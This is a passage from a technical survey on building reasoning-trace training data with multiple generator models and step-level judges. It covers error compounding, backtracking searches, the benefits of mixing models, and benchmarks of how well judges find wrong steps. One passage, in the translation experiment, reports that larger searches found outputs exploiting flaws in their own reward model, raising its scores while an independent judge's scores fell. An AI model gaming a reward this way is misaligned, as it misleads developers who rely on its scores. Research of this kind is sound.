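Now suppose that half of the wrong steps are plausible and each judge accepts them 60% of the time, while no judge ever accepts the other half. A single judge still accepts 30% of wrong steps on average. A majority of three accepts 97% of right steps and 32% of wrong ones, so the share of accepted steps that are right stays at exactly 87.5%. A very large panel accepts all the right steps and all the plausible wrong ones. The share of accepted steps that are right drops to 82%, and the share of eight-step chains that are right throughout drops from 34% to 21%.

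Under Iyengar's general condition, majority voting lowers the purity that a search can reach if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. Language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. CoMCTS averages ratings instead of counting votes, but neither method can remove an error that all four models share.

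### Amplifying weak generators

Judging single steps saves the most computation when chains are long. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a generator that writes random zeros and ones, and a task whose only correct output is *D* zeros in a row. If the search checks only whole strings, it needs 2*ᴰ* × *D* calls to the generator on average. If a perfect judge checks each digit as it appears, the search can keep the correct ones and needs only 2*D* calls on average. For 20 digits, checking whole strings takes about 21 million calls, and checking each digit takes 40.

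In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a group of weak generators and a judge that has to learn its task. They call a set of generators α-good for a problem if, after every correct prefix that the set produces, at least one generator gives a correct next step with probability at least α. This can be a different generator for each prefix, so one might be good at calculus, another at induction and a third at geometry.

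A single α-good generator working alone may complete a chain of *L* steps correctly with probability only α*ᴸ*. With α = 0.2 and *L* = 8, that is about 2.6 in a million. Balcan and colleagues improve on this with a simple filter:

1. Ask all *N* generators for a next step, and have the judge check each proposal.
2. If the judge accepts any, add one of them to the chain and move on. If it accepts several, take the one from the generator that comes first in a fixed order.
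3. If it rejects them all, ask again, for up to (1/α) ln(*NL*/δ) rounds. Here δ is a small failure probability that the developer chooses.
4. If the rounds run out, output "I don't know".

For four generators, eight steps and δ = 0.01, the limit is 41 rounds per step. With a perfect judge, the search would need at most five rounds per step on average, or 40 for the whole chain. The unjudged generator would need about 390,000 complete attempts.

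The theorem covers imperfect judges too. Let γ be the share of problems for which the set is α-good. With probability at least 1 − δ, training produces a system with these two properties:

- It outputs a wrong trace on at most a share ε*ₛ* of problems.
- It outputs "I don't know" on at most a share (1 − γ) + ε*c* + ε*ₛ* + δ.

ε*ₛ* bounds how often false acceptances derail the search on a random problem, and ε*c* bounds how often false rejections do. False rejections can make the system give up, but only false acceptances can lead to a wrong trace.

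These limits are much stricter than they look because they apply to whole problems. With α = 0.2, a single generator makes about four wrong proposals for each right one, or 32 over eight steps. To keep the probability of accepting any of these at 1%, the judge could accept only about 0.03% of wrong steps. With the earlier judge (*c* = 0.9, *s* = 0.3), only about 0.1% of finished chains would be correct at every step. That is more than 400 times the 2.6 in a million expected without a judge, but still too low to be of much practical use.

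To train such a judge, Balcan and colleagues let it run searches on sample problems. An expert checks its verdicts, and the judge updates after a mistake. They then use a second sample to choose among the versions that training produced. The overall error ε falls as the sample grows. It is split between false acceptances and false rejections in proportion to the maximum number of each that the judge can make while learning. If the maximums are 1 false acceptance and 99 false rejections, and ε is 10%, then ε*ₛ* is 0.1% and ε*c* is 9.9%. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the system might answer "I don't know" on up to 21% of problems.

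A judge that must never accept a wrong step may have to reject many correct ones. For example, if exactly one of 1,000 possible steps is wrong and the judge cannot tell which, it has to reject each unfamiliar step until the expert has approved it, which could mean 999 false rejections. If the judge is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept every step until it accepts the wrong one, at which point it has identified the wrong step.

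The main assumption is that training could produce a perfect judge, meaning one that agrees with the expert on every step. The expert's labels must also be free of errors. Balcan and colleagues leave noisy labels and classes of judges that contain no perfect one as open problems. It's hard to see how a developer could confirm the main assumption for a language model that judges ordinary prose, so the theorem is better read as a description of what good judging would achieve than as a guarantee for existing pipelines.

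The expert must also reject steps that are valid but lead nowhere. Otherwise, a chain for the baker's problem could repeat "36 = 36" until it ran out of steps, without any false acceptances.

α is close to zero if there is a step that every model in the group has almost no chance of getting right, so the group needs generators with different weaknesses. Iyengar proves a related result for whole solutions. Giving a second model a small part of a fixed budget raises the chance that at least one solution is correct only if the second model does better than the first on the problems the first still fails.

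### When the generator reacts to rejections

Balcan and colleagues show that training the judge on records of an expert working with the generators, though it would take less work, can fail if a generator receives the verdicts on its earlier proposals and adapts to them.

In the counterexample, the generator normally draws most of its steps from a huge set that contains a single wrong step. If the judge ever rejects a correct step, the generator starts proposing that wrong step about half the time. An expert never rejects a correct step, so the records contain no example of this change, and they probably don't contain the wrong step either.

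A judge trained on these records makes many false rejections if it rejects unfamiliar steps. If it accepts them, it will eventually reject a correct step by mistake, which leads the generator to propose an unfamiliar bad step, and the judge will accept that step. A judge trained on searches guided by its own verdicts encounters such bad steps during training, so the expert can label them. For the same number of training problems, the record-trained judge's rate of false acceptances can be higher by a factor that grows with the complexity of the class of judges.

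This is a worst case, and the proof doesn't show how often real generators behave this way. The risk also depends on the pipeline. In CoMCTS, the generators receive the question and the accepted steps, so they can't react to a rejected proposal within a search. In Marco-o1 v2, the reflecting model responds to a failed answer.

### How small errors in step values add up

Many searches use graded values, such as rollout scores, instead of yes-or-no verdicts. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-letter example to show how slight errors in these values can compound.

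A generator writes a chain of *H* letters, choosing A, B or C with equal probability each time. A chain is good if it contains no C. The true value of a prefix without a C is the probability that none of the remaining letters is C, which is 2/3 raised to the number of letters left. A prefix with a C has a value of zero.

Now suppose the estimated values are correct, except that they are 10% too high whenever the last letter is A. The search picks each letter with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the estimated value. It never picks C. It should pick A and B equally often, but their weights are 1.1 and 1, so it picks A 52.4% of the time.

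In a chain of 10 letters, this gives an average of 5.24 As instead of 5, which would be hard to notice. In a chain of 10,000 letters, it gives about 5,238, while a correct sampler would almost never stray more than 200 from 5,000. At this length the two samplers produce almost entirely different chains, although no single value was more than 10% off. In general, for an error of size ε, the gap between the actual and the intended mix grows at least in proportion to ε√*H* until it approaches its maximum.

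This happens because the search only moves forward. Once another letter follows the A, the new prefix has its own value and the bonus for ending in A no longer applies, but the search has already chosen the A because of that bonus.

All the chains in this example are good, so the judge's error reduces their variety. In the baker's problem, a judge that slightly preferred selling before baking would fill the data with chains in that order. A 10% error doesn't matter much in chains of seven or eight steps, but it could matter more if the search scores each token, because a chain may have thousands of tokens.

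Botta and colleagues show that even a perfect yes-or-no judge can distort how often each good output appears. For example, if a string has three random digits, each 0 or 1, and is good when it contains a 0, there are seven good strings. The judge rejects nothing until the string begins 11, and then it forces the last digit to be 0. As a result, 110 appears a quarter of the time, and each of the other six appears an eighth of the time.

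### Backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, called VGB, lets the search go back at random. At each move, it can either add a step or erase the last one. The weight for adding a step is the generator's probability for it times the estimated value of the new prefix. The weight for erasing is the estimated value of the current prefix. (The search also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.)

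In the three-letter example, suppose the current prefix ends in B and has a value of 1. The weights are then 0.55 for adding A, 0.5 for adding B and 1 for erasing, so the search erases on 48.8% of moves. If the prefix ends in A instead, the weight for erasing rises to 1.1, and the search erases on 51.2% of moves. The inflated value makes the search more likely to add an A but also more likely to remove it again. These effects cancel, so As and Bs end up in the right proportions.

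Backtracking also helps when a judge's scores lag a step behind. In another of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the value of each prefix reflects every step except the newest. All candidates for the next step therefore have the same value, which gives a forward search no guidance, but a search that can backtrack can use that value to decide whether to undo the previous step.

The main theorem requires an outcome check that gives the exact reward for every finished chain, and an estimated value for every prefix that is within a constant factor of the true one. Under these conditions, the finished chains come out in the intended proportions, to any precision the developer chooses. The number of moves in a run grows roughly with *H*². A run may end in an unfinished chain and have to be repeated, so the total grows roughly with *H*³, though a known refinement reduces this to *H*². Under a weaker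 condition on average errors, the search still gives typical good chains a reasonable share of the output, but the proven running time is much longer.

Pipelines that produce traces often have a known answer for each question, so they could meet the first condition. The second condition rules out hard pruning. If a judge gives a sound prefix a value of zero, the search never enters it, and backtracking can't recover it. The intended output also includes any wrong chain that passes the outcome check, such as the baker chain that begins "3 × 12 = 38" and ends in 24.

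Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on small tasks such as balanced brackets and test cases for a Python function. On the three-letter task with trained values, its advantage over forward sampling grew with the length of the chain. On the Python task, it came closer to the intended distribution of lengths (an error of 69.8 against 92.2) and did about as well on the two other measures. These gains mostly required extra computation, and none of the tasks involved ordinary reasoning traces.

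Botta and colleagues use a simpler rule. When the judge rejects a prefix, the search erases the last few tokens and replaces them with the generator's most probable tokens, up to a fixed number of times. It uses probable tokens because generators make more mistakes after an unusual prefix. It erases several tokens for the same reason, since erasing only the last one may leave the model stuck. In a test where CodeLlama, a model for writing code, wrote Python test cases with a trained judge, this rule gave more accurate and diverse results than ordinary rejection sampling and used less computation.

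Yu and colleagues work out when going back after a run of rejections helps. In their version, the search also rejects the previous step if the judge has rejected a set number of proposals after it. On long problems, this beats simple resampling only if the judge rejects proposals more often after a wrong prefix than after a right one, and the set number isn't too small.

With *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.3, the judge rejects 28% of proposals after a right prefix. After a wrong prefix, it rejects 70% if every further step counts as wrong and *s* stays the same. A run of rejections is then a good sign of an earlier error. But after "3 × 12 = 38", the step "38 − 20 = 18" is correct arithmetic, and a judge that checks only whether each step follows from the last would accept it as readily as any other correct step. Going back after a run of rejections would then bring no benefit. Repeated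 rejections may also just mean that the step is hard. At *p* = 0.1, the judge rejects 64% of proposals even after a right prefix.

### Using the judge's scores less aggressively

A search can also limit the damage from a bad judge by not always taking the step with the highest score. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for answering questions. It uses two scores between 0 and 1, one estimating whether the new step is correct and the other whether the prefix will lead to a correct answer.

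The search multiplies the two scores, raises the product to a chosen power and accepts the step with the resulting probability. If it rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of the five at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five chains independently this way and returns the most common answer.

The power determines how strongly the judge's scores affect which steps the search accepts. Suppose one step has scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has 0.95 for both. With a power of 1, the search accepts the first with probability 72% and the second with probability 90%. With a power of 10, the probabilities are 4% and 36%, so a modest difference in scores becomes a large difference in the chance of acceptance.

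If the scores are exact, each step that the search accepts before the fifth rejection follows the method's target distribution exactly. This does not hold for steps where the search reached the fallback, which were 67% of steps with a power of 10.

Fadeeva and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm from wrong scores. With a power of 1, errors of up to 5% in the judge's correctness score for each of eight steps could shift at most 19% of the probability to different chains. With a power of 10, the limit rises to 96%, which guarantees almost nothing. Yet a power of 10 gave the best average accuracy in their main experiment, so the theory doesn't explain why the method works best at that setting.

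That experiment used a small mathematics model as the generator and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model as the judge, on five tests of mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The new method averaged 63.1%. The best version of beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring candidates at each step, reached 60.7%. Beam search guided only by step correctness, without a vote, reached 46.0%, below the 47.9% for a single chain with no judge. It beat the single chain in mathematics, the judge's specialty, but did worse on science, common sense and logic.

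One of its failures shows that a judge that scores only correctness can reward steps that make no progress. The problem defines a sequence in which each term is twice the previous one plus 1, and asks a question about prime numbers. Beam search kept calculating more terms. Each step was correct and scored about 1.0, but none brought the solution closer. The second score is meant to prevent this.

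The gentler method also fails when the judge misunderstands the task. In one example, the question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page between "parrot" and "property". The correct answer is yes, because dictionaries are in alphabetical order. The judge gave fairly high scores to steps based on finding a connection in meaning between the words, and these scores led the search to the wrong answer. A plain majority vote without the judge gave the correct answer.

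### What the models leave out

In the accepted-step formula and in Balcan and colleagues' theorem, a chain with even one wrong step counts as wrong. But real generators sometimes correct their own errors, and Mulberry's reflection passages include wrong steps by design. The share of chains with no wrong steps therefore understates the share that could be useful.

These models also treat all wrong steps alike. A slip in a side calculation counts the same as a misreading of the question, although a student would learn something much worse from the misreading.

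The largest gap is that the theorems describe the chains a search produces but don't cover a student model that trains on them. In the example with an outcome check, adding a judge raised the share of chains that are right throughout from 38% to 84%, but only training experiments can measure how much better a student would reason after training on the cleaner set.

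## Whether mixing models finds more correct chains

In theory, adding a generator helps when it solves questions that the others do not. Researchers can test whether real models differ enough for this to matter by evaluating the search itself, before any student trains on the chains. They usually measure the search success rate, the share of questions for which a search finds at least one chain ending in the known correct answer.

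### The Mulberry experiment

Huang and colleagues measured this rate on 1,000 geometry questions for CoMCTS, in which several models write and rate the steps together. They started with GPT-4o and added the other three models one at a time. The maximum number of paths in the table assumes their usual limit of 20 rounds, with one path per model in each round.

| Models | Search success rate | Gain in points | Maximum paths per question |
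|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answering directly | 58.2% | | 1 |
| Search with GPT-4o alone | 63.8% | 5.6 | 20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B added | 66.2% | 2.4 | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision added | 69.7% | 3.5 | 60 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B added | 80.2% | 10.5 | 80 |

The success rate rises with each added model, but so does the number of attempts. The search may stop as soon as one path reaches the known answer, so the rate roughly measures how often at least one of many attempts succeeds, and more attempts would raise it even without new models. The judge changes too, because GPT-4o rates only its own steps when it works alone, while the full group averages four ratings. The biggest gain came from Qwen2-VL-72B, the largest of the three added models. Huang and colleagues don't report how it does by itself, so it might account for most of the improvement.

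One result suggests that variety matters. Searching up to 20 paths from GPT-4o gained only 5.6 points over a single direct answer. A model guessing at random on a four-option question would pick the right option at least once in 20 tries 99.7% of the time, so GPT-4o must have repeated many of its wrong answers or discarded correct chains because it rated them too low. Repetition is likely in CoMCTS because later rounds continue from a prefix already in the tree, so 20 independent samples might have done better.

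Huang and colleagues also compared four-model CoMCTS with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. CoMCTS solved 80.2% of the questions in 12.7 rounds on average, while the ordinary search solved 63.8% in 42.1 rounds. But the ordinary search seems to have used only GPT-4o, and CoMCTS with GPT-4o alone also solved 63.8%. The higher success rate therefore seems to come from the added models and attempts rather than the search procedure.

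Rounds are also a poor measure of compute, because a CoMCTS round uses much more than an ordinary one. At four paths per round, 12.7 rounds produce about 51 paths.

The average of 12.7 rounds is hard to reconcile with the stopping rule. If GPT-4o's first path were right as often as its direct answers, 58.2% of the searches would end after one round, and the average would be only 8.9 even if all the others ran for 20. Perhaps the group's ratings often cut correct chains, or GPT-4o did worse when it had to write out steps.

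### Separating variety from extra attempts

A fair test would vary only the generators and keep the compute, judge and stopping rule the same. One version of the search could use GPT-4o for all four generators, another could use Qwen2-VL-72B for all four, and a third could use the mix. Comparing these with independent samples from the best single model, at the same budget, would show whether the tree helps at all. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki, 2026) uses this kind of rule for single-model searches, giving every method, including repeated sampling, 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per question. For models of different sizes, the budget should also reflect the compute each token takes.

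Mixing models can solve more or fewer questions than using one model for the same number of tries, depending on where each model fails. Suppose model A has a 20% chance per try of solving each question in one half of a set and a 2% chance in the other half, while model B has the opposite strengths. Twenty tries per question from A would solve 66% of the questions on average, while ten from each model would solve 91%. If A instead had a 20% chance on every question and B only 5%, twenty tries from A would solve 99% and the mix 94%.

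### A test with equal numbers of calls

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Search for Complex Problem Solving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to this comparison. Its method, Mixture-of-Search-Agents, answers questions with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Ministral-8B and GLM-4-9B. The baseline runs the same search with Llama alone and makes about the same number of model calls. Since the models are similar in size, the compute should be roughly equal too.

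The search breaks a problem into sub-questions. At each node, the models propose four sub-questions and write four answers to each, and a majority vote picks one answer. The reward is the level of agreement in a majority vote. The search doesn't use a known answer to choose its path or decide when to stop.

Mixing models raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 79.0% across three mathematics tests and one common-sense test. In a fuller version, models also read all the candidate answers and write improved ones before the vote. Average accuracy was then 78.3% with Llama in every role and 80.0% with the mix. These gains are small. In the first comparison, the gain on MATH-500 was 1.6 points, or eight questions. It grew to 21 questions when the search could also use other moves, such as rephrasing the problem.

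Yang and colleagues also tried to make Llama's output more varied by raising its sampling temperature from 0.25 to 1.25. Accuracy rose and then fell, but it stayed below that of the mix. This is fairly good evidence that other models provide a kind of variety that more random sampling does not.

The comparison has no baseline that searches with GLM-4 alone, even though GLM-4 was slightly better than Llama at writing single chains (71.2% against 70.0% on average). Some of the gain may therefore come from adding a better model for certain tests. That can't explain all of it, because Llama was the best of the four models on MATH-500 and the mix still improved on it.

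With the number of calls held roughly constant, accuracy rose as the number of models in the search increased from one to four, except for a slight drop from three to four on MATH-500.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) offers a possible reason why a single model stops producing new ideas. In its tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, beam search with Llama-3.1-8B produced mostly near-duplicate continuations, with a text similarity above 0.95. Steps with more varied alternatives led to higher accuracy. But text similarity is a rough measure, since "36 − 20 = 16" and "36 − 20 = 14" look almost the same even though only the first is correct.

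Some evidence also comes from stronger models. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025) introduced a search that chooses between writing a new answer and refining an old one. The company Sakana AI tried a multi-model version on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. According to a results caption reproduced by the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, the search with OpenAI's o4-mini solved more puzzles than repeated sampling from o4-mini, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 improved the result further. Each method had 250 attempts per puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The caption doesn't give a result for Gemini alone, so the gain from adding models could come from their strength rather than from mixing them. VentureBeat describes one puzzle on which the other two models corrected a wrong attempt by o4-mini.

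### When a weak model joins the search

*Ensembling Large Language Models with Process Reward-Guided Tree Search* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate judge to choose among several models' steps. In each round of the search, called LE-MCTS, a randomly chosen model adds one line to a promising prefix, and the judge, the Math-Shepherd process reward model, scores it. The value of a prefix depends on its best continuation, not the average, because one good continuation is enough. After up to 200 rounds, the search returns the finished chain with the highest score.

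The model pool contained Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 9B and two mathematics models, DeepSeek-Math 7B and Rho-Math 7B. LE-MCTS scored 45.2% on MATH-500 and 71.1% on MQA, a set of questions from graduate admissions tests. These scores were 3.6 and 4.3 points above the best other method on each test. On three easier tests, the difference ranged from −0.5 to 1.4 points.

On both harder tests, the next best method used a single model. On MATH-500, Gemma-2 reached 41.6% when the judge picked the best of its nine chains, compared with 36.0% when the nine chains came from a mix of models. Simply pooling the models' chains was therefore worse than choosing the right model.

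On MATH-500, LE-MCTS took almost five times as long per question as picking the best of nine mixed chains. With only 25 rounds, it still took 1.8 times as long, and its scores fell to 43.4% on MATH-500 and 65.5% on MQA, below the 66.8% that DeepSeek-Math reached alone on MQA with beam search. Park and colleagues also report the best of three exploration settings for each test. With the middle setting, the gains would be 2.0 and 2.2 points. They don't report LE-MCTS with one model, so the results don't separate the benefit of mixing models from that of a longer search.

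The 45.2% on MATH-500 came from three models. In the ablation on the choice of models, adding Llama-3, which solved only 12% of the problems with a single chain, reduced the score to 40.0%, below Gemma-2's best-of-nine score. On MQA, two models scored 71.1% and all four scored 67.5%. Because the search picks models at random, a weak model gets the same share of rounds as a strong one, and the judge apparently didn't reject enough of its bad steps.

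Park and colleagues chose which models to include by testing each one on 16 synthetic questions per dataset. This identified some of the weak models, but the test was too small to rank similar models reliably.

### Coordinating models to produce data

In *Multi-Agent Sampling*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed Tree Search-based Orchestrated Agents (TOA), a search to produce training data. TOA works with whole answers instead of steps. It chooses which model to run next and which earlier answer that model should refine, and a reward model scores the result. They compared methods by the number of arithmetic operations as well as the number of samples.

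The main test was AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers to everyday requests. Each method produced 160 answers per request, and the reward model picked one. When five large models supplied equal shares of the answers, the picked answers won 58.6% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 62.5% when Mistral-Large supplied all 160. TOA won 72.2%, but part of its advantage came from refining answers. A refinement search with only Mistral-Large won 67.9%, 4.3 points less than TOA.

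In translation, TOA scored 84.05 and the refinement search with Llama-3.1-70B alone scored 83.70, but TOA used 25% more compute. On 100 MATH problems, a plain mix of four small models did no better than a mix of the best two. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models in a mix need to be about equally good.

They also observe that models rarely refined their own answers in the highest-reward refinement sequences, and take this as support for using different models. But with five models, a random choice would pick a different one 80% of the time.

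In the translation test, larger searches also started to find translations that exploited errors in TOA's own reward model. As the number of translations per sentence grew from 80 to 1,280, that model's scores kept rising, while scores from a separate, larger model rose and then fell. A judge's score therefore can't replace correct answers as a measure of search success. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, recommends Monte Carlo tree search only when the reward model is at least 90% accurate.

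### Searches under a fixed budget

A comparison at equal compute also depends on how well each search uses that compute. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested two single-model searches with limits of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per question.

The first, a version of Monte Carlo tree search called DPTS, needs many samples before its step values become useful. With Llama-3.1-8B, it failed to finish even one chain on 74% of MATH-500 questions at 3,000 tokens and on 31% at 10,000 tokens. CoMCTS should have less trouble because it generates paths through to an answer in every round.

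The second search, SSDP, merges steps that look alike. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, it finished a chain on 67% of the same questions. It used only about 2,000 tokens whatever its budget, because it merged most of its branches and had none left to extend. On GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model, 1,308 of 1,319 searches ended this way at the smallest budget, and accuracy stayed at about 24% even with larger budgets.

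More compute can even reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026), the accuracy of a search modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero levelled off on GSM8K and then fell as its token budget grew. With a different rule for choosing branches, the same kind of search kept improving. So when a single-model search stops finding correct chains, the cause may be its rule for choosing branches, and adding models could hide that problem without fixing it. Repeated independent sampling is a useful baseline because it doesn't depend on such a rule.

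### When one model is enough

Yang and colleagues also compared one model with four in majority voting without a tree. The table gives average accuracy on their four tests.

| Chains per question | Llama alone | Four models | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.7% | 74.8% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 74.6% | 77.1% | 2.5 |
| 128 | 77.0% | 77.9% | 0.9 |
| 256 | 77.0% | 77.5% | 0.5 |

The mix did as well with 32 chains as Llama did with 256, so it needed about an eighth as many samples. With 256 chains each, the mix kept little of its advantage. A developer who can draw many samples may therefore gain little from mixing, at least when a vote picks the answer. When producing traces, however, a developer can use the known answer to find a single correct chain among hundreds of wrong ones. More samples from one model then keep helping on any question it has some chance of solving, and adding another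 model helps most where that chance is close to zero.

Mixing is most promising when the models are about equally strong but fail on different questions. If one model is clearly better on nearly all questions, sampling it repeatedly is likely to find more correct chains for the same compute. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* likewise recommends choosing models for how well they complement each other, not just for accuracy or variety. Developers could test how well their models complement each other by giving each the same compute on a few hundred questions and counting the questions that only one model solves.

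## Tests of judges on reasoning with known errors

The search success rate counts the chains that end in the right answer, but not how many of them contain a wrong step that the judge missed. To measure that, researchers test judges on reasoning with known errors. They either take traces in which people have marked the first wrong step or plant an error in a sound trace, then ask a judge whether the reasoning contains an error and where.

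Marked errors are ones models really make, but marking them takes experts a lot of time. Planted errors are easy to produce, and researchers know the exact position and type of each one, but they may be easier to notice. If someone changes "3 × 12 = 36" to "3 × 12 = 38" in the baker's trace and leaves the rest alone, the next line still reads "36 − 20 = 16", and the mismatch reveals the error. A model that made this slip itself would probably then write "38 − 20 = 18".

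### Scoring a judge

The judge usually gets credit on a wrong trace only for naming the first wrong step, and on a right trace only for reporting no error. The position matters because a search prunes at a particular step, so naming a step too early would cut sound reasoning, and naming one too late would let the generators build on the error.

A single accuracy figure can hide a useless judge. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct cleared 96.3% of right traces but found the first error in only 19.0% of wrong ones. If nine out of ten traces in a test were right, its overall accuracy would be 89%. Many benchmarks therefore combine the accuracy on wrong traces, *a*, and on right traces, *b*, in a harmonic mean:

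$$F = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

This judge gets an *F* of 31.7%, and a judge that accepts everything gets zero. But *F* treats the two accuracies alike, and false acceptances harm the purity of training data more than false rejections do, so a developer choosing a judge needs to see both accuracies.

A judge can also be much more accurate at classifying individual steps than at finding the first error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests judges on the work of tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash in thinking mode classified 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in 65.8% of traces.

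### Older benchmarks and newer judges

BIG-Bench Mistake, from 2023, tests whether models can find the first wrong step in solutions to five kinds of puzzle. Conventional language models did badly on it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata repeated the test with reasoning models, which have extra training to think at length before they answer.

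| Task | GPT-4 | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 73.5% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 50.7% | 64.3% |

Reasoning training seems to help more on some tasks than on others. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B located 50.8% of errors in word sorting, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary version, but in arithmetic both located about 76%. The puzzles have been public for years, so some of the newer models may have trained on them.

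ProcessBench (2024) uses models' solutions to mathematics problems, from grade school to olympiad level, in which people marked the first error. The table gives results from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), collected in November 2026. The average is the mean *F* over four problem sets, and the table shows the easiest and the hardest of them.

| Judge | GSM8K, wrong / right traces | Omni-MATH, wrong / right traces | Average *F* |
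|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9% / 97.9% | 74.8% / 91.7% | 87.9% |
| GPRM-14B | 62.3% / 93.4% | 72.5% / 78.3% | 75.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% / 95.3% | 55.7% / 68.0% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8% / 96.9% | 36.6% / 90.9% | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5% / 96.9% | 28.2% / 90.5% | 58.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 32.4% / 91.7% | 14.2% / 73.0% | 31.5% |

The prompted judges in this comparison date from 2024, and o1-mini, a small reasoning model, already scored close to 88%, so ProcessBench probably no longer separates the strongest judges. It still shows how judges fail as problems get harder. Llama-3.3 accepted nearly as many of the correct traces on Omni-MATH as on grade-school problems, but it found far fewer of the errors. A search that uses such a judge would prune least reliably on hard questions, where the generators make the most mistakes.

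GPRM, a process reward model, reads the rest of the trace before it labels a step, which a judge in a search usually cannot do. In a diagnostic test by Zhang and colleagues, judging without the later steps put the first error in the right place in 49.2% of cases and in the wrong place in 37.6%. With the later steps, the share in the wrong place fell to 15.7%. Many of the earlier misplacements were detours that looked like mistakes until the trace used them. Scores from tests on complete traces may therefore overstate how well a judge would prune unfinished ones.

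PRMBench (2025) uses a language model to insert several types of error into correct solutions, then tests whether judges can assess every step. GPRM-14B scored 74.6 overall but 65.9 in the category for missing conditions. The same weakness appears in other tests.

### Frontier models' answers to hard problems

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted the kind of errors that a judge of the strongest models would have to catch, so they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics experts then spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so their solutions can't be checked against a short final answer. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, builds on an earlier mistake or makes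 a claim without enough support. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong.

For each judge, the paper gives the mean *m* of the accuracies on right and wrong steps, along with *F*. The two accuracies follow from these as

$$m \pm \sqrt{m(m-F)}.$$

The larger value should be the one for correct steps, since these judges tend to accept steps. The last column gives *F* for the separate task of finding the first error.

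| Judge | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | *F* for the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 52.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 62% | 60.6% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 52% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 44% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 2.5% |

When GPT-5 accepts a step, the odds that the step is right rise by a factor of about 4.4. For GPT-4.1 the factor is 1.1, which is hardly better than having no judge. The process reward models also did badly. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored an *F* of 78.3% on ProcessBench but 37.3% on the same task here.

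Pandit and colleagues examined cases where Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open judge, disagreed with the experts. The judge tended to accept claims with only partial support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input, and the judge passed the step without mentioning the gap.

Switching gpt-oss-120b from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised its *F* for single steps from 61.5% to 74.6%. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference, as one would expect if the verdicts share the same errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found first errors more reliably when told to label every step (an *F* of 62.8%) than when asked directly for the first error (52.5%), though some weaker judges did worse when labeling every step.

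*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives more recent figures for a related task, judging whole proofs. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. It caught only 55.1% of invalid proofs under a stricter score, which also requires the judge's explanation and the position of the error to agree with the experts. The difference doesn't matter if a developer just discards rejected proofs, but a search that pruned where the judge placed the error would often cut in the wrong place. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient, accepting 94.0% of valid proofs and rejecting 49.0% of invalid ones.

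### Noticing an error and locating it

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) used planted errors to test these two abilities separately. Its 450 solutions, typically 13 steps long, came from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions with human labels, and people had approved every step. In each solution, a language model rewrote a step from the middle so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it.

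They ran two tests. In the first, the judge saw the earlier steps and the step in question, as it would in a search. In the second, it read the whole chain and had to name the faulty step, if there was one. Each test also included the unaltered originals, to count false alarms.

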